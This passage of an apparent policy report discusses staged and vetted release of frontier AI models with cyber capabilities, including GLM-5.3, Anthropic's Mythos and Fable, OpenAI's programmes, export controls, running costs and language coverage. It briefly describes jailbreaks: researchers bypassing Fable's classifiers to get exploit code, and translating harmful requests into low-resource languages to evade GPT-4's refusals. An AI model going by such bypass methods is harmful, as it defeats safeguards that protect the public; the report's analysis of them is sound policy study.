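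One visible change was the licence, which had been MIT for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai added a condition for companies that offer the model as a service to others and have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must pass a security review whose scope and method Z.ai determines. The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud providers but none over a person with a private copy. By 2 September, Noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash.

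### Whether two weeks could have changed the decision

Two weeks is enough time for a preliminary assessment of a model. British and American government evaluators published one of Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. A fuller assessment takes longer. CAISI took 22 days from GLM-5.2's release to finish its study of that model, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became public.

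Z.ai could also have found the weakness that Fasano and colleagues later reported, because the techniques that got past the model's safeguards were simple. More training might then have made those techniques fail. But people running the published version could still have got round its safeguards, as CAISI notes of open-weight models in general.

Removing the dangerous ability would have been a much bigger job. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June, and all its gains came from long additional training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws and that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. To undo this, Z.ai would probably have had to repeat much of the training with different rewards and then check that the model could still find flaws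 for defenders, which looks like more than a fortnight's work.

Z.ai could still have kept the weights private, but it had announced the release period on the first day, confirmed it five days later, and does not appear to have named any test result that would lead it to cancel. It also had a commercial reason to proceed. By mid-September, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products or operations, and cybersecurity had become the first specialised market in which GLM-5.3 earned revenue at scale, according to Z.ai figures in the Securities Times. The two weeks could have improved the model's refusals and the licence, but they probably would not have changed the decision to publish.

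Greg Brockman of OpenAI used the announcement to warn companies to repair their systems before the weights were released, and Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Two weeks may be enough for a small project to fix an urgent problem, but it is often not enough for a hospital or bank.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab proposes that at each step, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, then use what it learns from that release to decide on the next. The evidence covers both the model and the world around it, including whether organisations can repair their systems early and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too risky to publish today may therefore become safe enough later if defences improve.

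The company admits that defenders need capable models to practise on, but that each time a developer widens access, it also lets in more people who could misuse the model. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with GPT-2, whose largest model helped both people building detectors and people trying to evade them.

Staging can reduce the conflict by changing the order in which people get access. A developer can start with people who will do the most for defence and are least likely to attack anyone, such as maintainers of widely used software. Each wider group will probably include more potential attackers for every person who repairs something important. If the early users fix the worst flaws, the model is less useful to an attacker who gets it later. This only works if they finish in time, so Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant.

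The rule sensibly avoids treating publication as all or nothing, and it lets a developer move towards openness without promising a date. However, it doesn't define how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines writes that access should widen "only when the evidence supports it", which suggests that a developer with unclear results shouldn't widen access yet. Two careful companies could still interpret the same results differently, and each would be judging its own product. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the intermediate steps, so it can earn money before it publishes a model as well as after.

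Inkling was an easy case for the rule because the company judged that the model's weights would add little to the risk from models already available. The rule would be harder to apply to a model well ahead of every other open-weight model, and it would also have to account for risks that grow after release. Better tools or further training can make published weights more dangerous a year later, and the developer can't then move back to a less open option.

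### How staging fails

Developers often begin a staged release without deciding what would make them stop. When OpenAI published the second size of GPT-2, it listed the factors behind its decision, including signs of misuse, demand for beneficial uses and the likelihood that others would copy the model. These were reasonable considerations, but OpenAI did not specify how much misuse would have stopped the next release. A developer under pressure to publish can almost always interpret such a list as supporting release. It would find this harder if it announced beforehand which results would halt the process, who would judge them, and what it would do if they were unclear.

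A stage can also be too short for its purpose. Testers can try known tricks against a model's refusals in days, but an outside assessment may take weeks, repairing old systems may take months, and misuse can take even longer to detect. A fixed two-week stage therefore suits the first task much better than the others. But if every stage is long, defenders could spend the time studying a model that attackers no longer need.

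Competitors limit how long a developer can usefully delay a release. Based on the gap AISI measured on cyber tasks, the developer of a leading closed model may have four to seven months before others can download a similar model. A company releasing open weights may have much less time. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5% on CyberGym, while Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, scores 80.0%. Delaying GLM-5.3 therefore kept little from people who only wanted to find flaws, but it mattered more for exploiting them, where GLM-5.3 was well ahead.

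Companies can informally agree to wait for each other, but one group outside the agreement can defeat it. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases similar to its own. The copy from Brown appeared that same week, and many other groups could have afforded the $50,000 needed to make one. Far fewer can afford to train a frontier model today, so coordination is more practical, but it would now have to include companies in both the United States and China.

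A developer may also never reach the last stage. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API in June 2020 and did not publish its weights. It gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, almost six years after the final GPT-2 release. It had not promised to publish GPT-3's weights, but its first reason, funding research, would still apply after any safety problem had been solved. DeepLearning.AI's 2026 article similarly contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable models for cybersecurity.

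People waiting for a model need to know whether the developer plans to publish it. A university may postpone a project for three months but choose another model if the wait is indefinite. A developer that can't promise to release the weights can still set a date for reviewing the decision and publish its reasons if it decides to keep waiting. Z.ai fixed a date for the release itself, which made planning easier for users but left the safety work less able to affect the release.

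## Limiting a model to vetted users

A developer can stop a staged release partway and limit the model to users it has approved. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this with the models that are best at breaking into computers. This lets people who defend computer systems use an ability that the companies consider too dangerous to release publicly, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

### Structured access

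*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a trained model is both information and a tool. The model is a file that people can copy and pass on, and it also does work for whoever sends it a request. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file.

He thought this worked better than publishing selected parts of a model, because no selection of parts permits only harmless uses. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

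Structured access combines two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet applicants and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from removing the controls on use or building a copy without them. The simplest way to do this is to offer only hosted access.

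Shevlane anticipated the objection that this would centralise power in technology companies. He answered that other organisations could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them. In 2026, the companies still made most of these decisions, and the US government became involved in some of the most important.

### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic promised up to $100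 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This raised the membership from about 50 in April to about 200.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked dangerous hacking requests in its conversations. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. As a result, ordinary programmers had some of their requests refused.

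On 21 August, Anthropic widened access for defenders by making Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Claude Security was then in a public test for Claude Enterprise customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access.

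Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is the same model as the public Fable 5.2 but without the cyber and biology safeguards. For security teams in the verification programme, Anthropic relaxes only the cyber safeguards and keeps the biology safeguards at every level.

### The export directive of June 2026

Three days after the June launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

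Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

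The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

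Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what people could already do. The government could still have worried that a later, broader bypass might unlock much more, since Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos.

Some early Glasswing members kept their access because the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco. Other businesses began restricting access by employee location. JPMorgan Chase cut off access for employees in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

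Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

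The directive also affected Anthropic's main competitor. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI said it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer. It may never have had a working account, although Heise, citing Bloomberg, listed it among the organisations that lost access through the order. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic invited the European Commission to arrange access after a meeting on 29 May, and that an ENISA official then confirmed the agency had none yet. ENISA therefore probably lost only the offer of access in June.

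*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had authority for its order. The department cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three earlier opinions in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives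 the weights or the code. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, but export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled programs, even though people can reverse-engineer those too with enough effort.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The legal doubts did little to help users in the meantime, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before disputing the requirement.

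### How the companies vet users now

Anyone who wants Anthropic's reduced safeguards applies through an online portal. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they protect their own accounts, for example with multi-factor login. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

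| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
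| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent research into flaws. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It normally logs members' activity to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

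OpenAI began with a more generous policy. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to users at the highest one, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It wanted to use objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate defenders of all sizes could qualify, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It divided its Daybreak security project into Blue and Red tiers in August, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

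OpenAI decides what an applicant may use based on the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours a company that makes software for millions of customers over a small water utility that needs only to protect itself. It is also harder to judge objectively than an applicant's identity.

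OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, initially to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", one level above "High", and plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. Over the same months, Anthropic became less restrictive, moving from a list of chosen partners to open applications, so the two programmes now look similar.

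### Who gets in and who chooses

In the spring, access to Mythos depended partly on reaching the right people at Anthropic. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Published criteria and target times for decisions are an improvement, because a lone researcher with a paid Claude subscription, a passport and a phone can now hope for an answer in two days.

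The higher levels are much harder for small applicants to get. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so even an independent researcher with an excellent record can't get approval to write exploits. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply recent evidence of its work. These are sensible precautions against criminals who set up a company to get access, but honest newcomers must also spend time and money to meet them.

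Rejected applicants cannot appeal to anyone outside Anthropic, but they can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can also revoke a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A bank would accept such terms from an ordinary software supplier because it could switch to another. Switching is harder here because only a few companies have models this strong, and they all vet their users.

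An applicant can also be refused because of its location. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel a member to share its access among its reasons for refusal. A hospital can't change either of these. The concern is reasonable, since an authoritarian government could order a local company to hand over its account, but refusing the hospital leaves it with weaker tools against the same attackers.

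Defenders in poorer countries must meet the same requirements with less money. They need a paid plan, and organisations must be formally registered. Glasswing members that used up their credits had to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it intends to extend the project to many more countries, but a small country's security agency has little reason to expect a quick answer. Even ENISA, which has the European Commission to negotiate for it, waited more than three months after the first offer.

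Open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic has offered them credits and donations. Credits help less than they appear to because volunteers still have to find time to use them. The Next Web (2026) wrote that "credits are not maintainers" when Anthropic announced the $35 million fund.

### Patching shared software on everyone's behalf

Anthropic's best answer to these complaints is that people can benefit from Mythos without using it. If Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a hospital that could never have joined. Anthropic chose the June members on this basis, estimating that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

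The early results support the argument. By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

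Repairs went more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were that severe. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and 75 (14%) had patches. The company expected more patches, as many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

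A small group with a powerful model can find flaws for everyone, but it can't make other people repair them. It also can't see many of the weaknesses that matter to one organisation, such as an old in-house program or a badly configured server. Anthropic accepts that a small group won't be enough, and wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools.

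### What a head start is worth

Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Defenders' head start is at most that long, and they can't spend all of it looking for flaws.

The second group of Glasswing members joined 56 days after the first. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Security researchers usually wait about another 45 days before they publish the details, so that users have time to install the patch. For a company in the second group, these delays add up to

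56 + 14 + 45 = 115 days.

If the gap is four months, or about 120 days, the company has five days to find, check and report a flaw before an attacker could have a comparable model, compared with about 95 days if the gap is seven months. Admitting the company a month earlier would give it 30 more days in either case, so a slow application process can use up most of a short head start.

This estimate is probably optimistic. Anthropic gave the two-week average when most of the reported flaws still had no patch, so the average may not yet include the slowest repairs. Many users also take longer than 45 days to update. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" for a time, according to CyberScoop.

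GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Z.ai published its weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of almost five months. The members who joined in June had less than three, although Anthropic had told them to expect many companies to have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months. ENISA got access about two weeks after the GLM weights came out, and the three-level programme opened in October. Mythos was still useful to these later users, but they had no head start over people using GLM-5.3.

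However, the flaws that early members fixed stay fixed, and a stronger restricted model gives members a new head start on flaws that only it can find.

### Access tiers set by capability

Some researchers want to take the choice of users away from developers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, place every AI system in one of three tiers:

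- Tier 1, for learning, covers deliberately limited models. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights.
- Tier 2, for research and development, covers substantially more capable models. Users register and identify themselves, with stricter checks for stronger models. Developers may publish some of the weights.
- Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes and with full records. Nobody may publish the weights.

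The body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, potential for harm in its intended field, declared purpose, and safety record. It would apply the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer couldn't get lighter rules by calling a powerful model educational.

An independent body could correct some of the unfairness in the company programmes, because it could publish one set of criteria for all developers and would have no products to sell. But the tiers restrict access to whole models. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so it would presumably belong in Tier 3, and ordinary people would lose a model that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of them. Anthropic's classifiers are imperfect, but they restrict dangerous requests and leave the model available for others.

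The rule that the highest tier applies has other odd results. It would put a modest model sold for use in financial markets in Tier 3 because of its field, even if an almost identical model sold to schools stayed in Tier 1. How independently a model acts also depends on the software around it, which users of a published model can write themselves.

Toh and Jain would also let the body move a model up a tier if users could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, as they can with nearly any open-weight model today. If applied strictly, this test would end most open releases in Tier 2, although Toh and Jain want that tier to preserve the benefits of openness.

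Enforcement would be harder still. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have already been released and can't be recalled, and a company in a country that rejected the scheme could publish the next such model. Toh and Jain suggest that international rules could come from a standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Companies follow those rules because otherwise their products wouldn't connect with everyone else's. A developer that ignored the access tiers would face no such penalty and might gain the customers its competitors turned away.

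## Making a released model usable by more people

Vetting deliberately keeps some people from using a model. Many others can't use even a model that is free to download, because they lack the hardware or skills, or because it works badly in their language. Those who can use it usually had no say in how the developer made it.

### What people need besides the files

*Beyond Release* sorts what people need to make use of a released model into three groups:

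- Resources: the hardware, storage and electricity to run the model, or the money to pay someone else to run it.
- Technical usability: a chat window or API, software tools, the skill to use them, and terms that don't exclude the user's age group or country.
- Utility: whether the model works in the user's language, accepts images or long documents, and knows about recent events.

By these measures, a closed model can be more accessible than an open-weight one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked people who work on AI safety how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one, even in that audience.

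Whatever makes a model easier to use for good purposes can also help people misuse it. A chat window lets both doctors and attackers use a model without writing code. Solaiman cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. Simple apps built on image generators have let people make fake sexual images, including of minors. Cheap fine-tuning lets a clinic adapt a model to its own work, but it can also remove the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Free computing credits help researchers with little funding, but they can also pay for an attack. A model that accepts very long inputs can read a whole case file, but attackers have used long inputs to get around refusals.

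*Beyond Release* lists such benefits and risks without estimating their sizes, which are unlikely to be equal. A good manual in Swahili would help thousands of teachers and probably few criminals. The cost of computing power may exclude more honest users than attackers.

### What it costs to run a large model and a small one

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and on the precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

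memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the end of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made it by training Kimi K3 further, so K3's requirements are a good guide. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits each, which gives

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

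At 16 bits per weight, a common training precision, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. K3's actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, which is more than the 4-bit estimate, partly because the format also stores a scaling number for each small group of weights.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the model uses a different set for each token and all the parameters have to be kept in memory.

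The computer also needs memory for the conversation it is working on. *Beyond Release* suggests adding about 20%, or more for very long documents or many simultaneous users. Adding 20% brings K3 to almost 1.9 terabytes. According to AMD, one of its latest AI processors holds 288 gibibytes (about 309 gigabytes), so a server with eight of them has more than enough memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of these processors or eight of NVIDIA's B300s. K3 needs at least 16 of NVIDIA's slightly older B200s.

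Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, ran K3 on 32 NVIDIA H100s, an even older type. It rents out all 32 for $64 an hour. Buying them would have cost about $800,000 at the early-2025 price of $25,000 each, excluding the servers that house them.

An 8-billion-parameter model is 350 times smaller. *Beyond Release* mentions a version of DeepSeek's R1 of this size that runs on a personal computer.

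| | 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| With 20% added | 1.7 terabytes, or 1.9 from the actual files | 4.8 gigabytes |
| Hardware | Eight of the newest data-centre processors, or 32 H100s | An ordinary laptop |
| Cost of running it all year | About $561,000 at Hyperstack's hourly price | Electricity, for someone who owns the laptop |
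| Who can afford it | Cloud providers, large companies, governments, a few well-funded universities | Most schools, clinics and small businesses, and many households |

Most people who want the larger model will therefore use it through a hosted service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a request contains 3,000 tokens and the model produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. It costs

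3,000 × $0.000002 + 1,000 × $0.00001 = $0.016.

A clinic that made 500 such requests in a day would pay Moonshot $8, while renting the 32 H100s for that day would cost $1,536. At these prices, renting becomes cheaper only above 4,000 requests an hour, day and night, if the machines can handle that many. For anyone who doesn't need control over the data or the model version, the practical benefit of Moonshot's open weights is that other companies can host the model and compete on price.

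That competition matters because hosted prices can rise. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Hosted access also requires an internet connection, a way to pay and a provider that accepts customers from the user's country.

High running costs are also a poor safeguard, because they do much more to exclude a permanent public service than to prevent a single attack. A clinic needs its model every day, but an attacker may need one for only a few hours. At Hyperstack's price, ten hours cost $640, which many criminals could afford if they had the skill to set the model up.

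The best open-weight models have become harder to run. In early 2025, one of the strongest was Llama 3.1 405B, which took up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. K3's files are almost four times as large, even at about half the precision. People with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla reports that in September 2026, the best model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best on a single processor scored 23 points below. The index combines scores from many tests.

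A much smaller model can be good enough for a narrow job, even if it can't draft a contract or search a code base for flaws. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model fits on the phone.

### Obstacles that software developers report

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey that the research firm ran with Mozilla in May 2026. It covered 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. Among developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

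Mozilla published the obstacles that 1,411 of the developers reported with open models. They could name more than one:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
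| No major challenges | 12% |

Developers named cost slightly more often than any other problem with open models, but it may not be why some stop using them. According to Mozilla, those who had stopped named cost about as often as those who still used them. The two groups differed on practical problems with operating the models.

SlashData also doubts that money is the main barrier. Among professional developers, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises ran closed models in production, but for open models the shares were 53% and 57%. If money or expertise were the problem, large enterprises should have been much more likely than small businesses to run open models too. SlashData concludes that the tools for hosting and updating open models need the most work. This is plausible, but large enterprises may also already have contracts with closed providers and little reason to take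 on the extra work of running open models.

The survey is less informative about people whom cost excludes altogether, because everyone in it was already building with AI. Mozilla's regional figures have no row for Africa, and the regions listed account for almost the whole sample. Complaints about computing costs hardly differ between those regions, at 26% in North America and 28% in both South Asia and South America. Support differs more clearly, and cheaper processors alone would not close that gap. In South Asia, 31% of developers lacked specialised support, compared with 16% in North America, and 5% had no major challenges, compared with 21% in North America.

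### Languages with little training data

A model is of limited use to people who don't speak a language it handles well. In early 2025, according to *Beyond Release*, Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, while the list for DeepSeek's V3 had about 70, including Amharic, Burmese and Zulu. These lists don't show how well a model works in each language. In OpenAI's 2023 tests using the same multiple-choice exam in different languages, GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 62.0% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers. Newer models do much better overall, but buyers still need a score for the specific language they need, because an average over many languages can hide a bad score.

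Safeguards can also be weaker in these languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and to translate the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% of them in at least one of the low-resource languages. The attack required no knowledge of the languages, so weak safeguards in Zulu were a danger to English speakers too. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the 79% figure can't be applied to current models.

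More recently, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The results, published in June 2025, showed that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the kind of harm. Both people and another AI model checked the answers, and they did not always agree. A developer that relies on an AI grader could therefore overestimate a model's safety in Telugu because the grader is bad at Telugu. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling in 17 languages, which is still a small share of the languages people use with such models.

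Developers also have to detect misuse after release. Solaiman warns that monitoring is hard in languages with few resources, and points to the devastating consequences when social media companies failed to do it. A developer that adds a language must therefore find speakers who can recognise threats and scams in it. For an open-weight model, the developer has to do this before publishing the weights.

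Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that funders treat training data in local languages as public infrastructure. They also say that being able to test and audit a model locally is a precondition for adopting it. Requiring this before adoption seems right, because a health ministry that can't test a model in its patients' language has to trust a developer that may not have tested it in that language either.

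### Four meanings of "democratising" AI

Companies often say that they are democratising AI when they make it cheaper or easier to use. Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguish four things that people mean by the word:

- Democratising use means that more people can use AI.
- Democratising development means that more people can help design and build it.
- Democratising profits means that the money and other value it creates are spread more widely.
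- Democratising governance means that more people can influence decisions about AI, including whether and how a company develops or releases it.

Publishing a model's weights helps people use it, at least if they can run it or pay a host. It also helps with development because outsiders can adapt the model, though they can't change how the original developer trained it.

Open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla. Users keep some of the difference because they pay less. But lower prices don't compensate the people whose writing or speech went into the training data, and low revenue makes it harder for open developers to fund the next model.

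Of the four aims, publishing weights does least to democratise governance. The company still decides alone to release the model, and nobody else can reverse that decision. Seger and colleagues point out that the aims can conflict, and that a democratic process might decide against wider access to a particular model. For example, a city's residents might want to ban cheap tools for making fake sexual images, even though the ban would make AI less widely usable. A developer that wants credit for democratising AI should therefore say which of the four aims it means.

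### What participants decided in three projects

BigScience, which produced the language model BLOOM in 2022, is a well-documented attempt to share a model's development and some of its governance. Hugging Face coordinated the researchers, who came from over 60 countries, and France provided computing time worth about €3 million on the public supercomputer Jean Zay.

Participants in the BLOOM project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On those speakers' advice, they expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to a broader group of Indic languages. Any three or more fluent participants could then add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the text processing. BLOOM ended up with 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants also wrote the project's ethical charter and the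 model's responsible-use licence.

The participants could not decide how much computing power they had, which limited the size of the model, and they could not include text that nobody had written or digitised. About 30% of the training data was English and about 0.02% was Swahili, and several other African languages had far less. A group could get its language included without getting a model that worked well in it. Since the participants were mostly researchers with time to volunteer, the people who had written the training text generally had no vote.

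Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, was publicly funded, but the public had little say in its design. Public universities trained it on a public supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. About 40% of the data was not in English. Website owners could keep their content out of the training data, because the team excluded sites that had opted out of AI crawling and applied recent opt-outs to pages collected earlier. However, owners had no say in how the model would behave. Researchers at the universities made the main design choices, and Swiss taxpayers could influence those choices only indirectly, through the institutions they fund.

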